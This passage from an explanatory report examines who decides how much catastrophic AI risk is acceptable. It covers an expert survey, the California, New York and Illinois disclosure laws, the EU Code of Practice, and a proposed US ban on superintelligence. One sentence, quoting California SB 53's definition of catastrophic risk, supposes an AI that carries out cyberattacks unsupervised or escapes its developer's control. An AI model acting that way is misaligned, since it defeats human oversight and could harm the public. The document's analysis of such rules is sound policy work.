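Of all 98 statements, the experts gave the least support to leaving the thresholds to companies alone. They gave the second-most support to the warning that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54 on average). They also worried that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

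Participants were less enthusiastic about asking ordinary people. Support for taking input from the public averaged 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions, 1.12 for AI companies, and 1.04 for the people most affected. Some participants thought the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much. Distinguishing the public from the people most affected is sensible for many technologies, but extinction would affect everyone.

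The survey is better evidence for shared control in general than for a limit on extinction risk. Schuett and colleagues used "threshold" to mean any preset point at which a company must do more, including one based on how much computing power it uses for training. The experts were also evenly divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, so the results can't show what frontier developers think.

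The same researchers ran an open online consultation, and 45 people responded. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. The researchers had advertised it through the OECD's AI website, email and LinkedIn, and three participants had also taken the expert survey, so it was a poor test of public opinion. The Quinnipiac poll on independent safety standards is better evidence that the public doesn't want companies to decide alone.

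### What disclosure laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of these laws requires the developers to tell the public how much risk they accept.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised AI, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Like xAI's framework, the definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability. It also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction.

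Developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify models with dangerous capabilities, but these are different from acceptance thresholds, which state how much risk a developer will tolerate. For example, a company might explain that any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs extra safeguards. It wouldn't have to say what chance of an attack it would tolerate once those safeguards were in place.

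Companies must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require those summaries to include a probability, so a phrase such as "very unlikely" would probably comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could stop an executive from telling the public that a model is safe while telling colleagues that it isn't. But the ban covers only risks from the company's own models, and a p(doom) usually concerns AI as a whole. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't apply to an executive who refuses to give a number, because refusing isn't a statement.

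The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same clause on thresholds, except that companies must describe their approach "in detail". A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York would therefore enforce whatever limit a company chose for itself. This could discourage companies from choosing a strict or precise limit, because a loose or vague one is harder to break.

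Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the auditor only checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't decide whether the risk is acceptable, so a company that openly allowed a 10% chance of catastrophe could pass if it kept to that limit.

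The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In all three states, companies send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these assessments are exempt from public records laws. They may be the most important assessments, since employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are most worried about unreleased models. Companies have good reasons to keep some details from hackers and competitors, but they could publish their overall estimates of the risk without revealing how to cause the harm.

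#### The European code of practice

European rules come closer to having companies state how much risk they accept. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their most advanced models. They must set and justify criteria for which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

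However, companies can give the estimates in words such as "moderate", and they define the criteria mainly by what a model can do. So a company can follow every step without writing down an acceptable probability of catastrophe. It also makes the final judgement itself, but it must give the AI Office, a public body, a detailed justification that the office can question. The justification must include the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

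The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, requires a company's framework to describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. A company could answer that they don't. The code also lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to learn about a model's effects on people, but doesn't require companies to ask anyone how much risk they would accept.

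| Rule | What companies must describe | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company | The framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The company | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company | The same, and a redacted audit report |
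| EU code of practice | Criteria for acceptable risk, with a justification | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | Summaries, when needed to reduce risks |

The last entry, from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, means that Europe's regulators may learn a good deal about how much risk the companies tolerate, while ordinary Europeans learn much less. A regulator accountable to the public could still use that information to set a limit later.

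### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026. Under the bill, companies would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, according to their summary of the bill. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans to the agency before development and get its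 approval before public deployment.

This would meet the demand for an accountable body to set the limit on risk, since Congress would decide on superintelligence and the agency on the rest. The ban on superintelligence would in effect set that limit at zero, regardless of the benefits or the evidence of safety. That is stricter than many Americans seem to want. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 30% would never allow superhuman AI. A future Congress could repeal the ban if researchers found a way to confirm that the technology was safe.

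The ban could also cover much more than superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than the best people. The bill's definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so someone would have to decide whether existing models already qualify. Casar, who was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs from AI, said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

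An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere, so A's worry would apply to the whole country. The bill would make an international ban a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this. The ban could increase the total risk if less careful developers abroad took the lead, or reduce it if the ban persuaded other governments that the United States was serious.

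Employees of several leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games", Cappelletti reports. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Both want the law to stop the most dangerous part of building advanced AI. We wouldn't expect that from people who are unusually willing to accept risk, though employees who publicly endorse such a bill are unlikely to be typical.

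The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Some AI safety campaigners also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".
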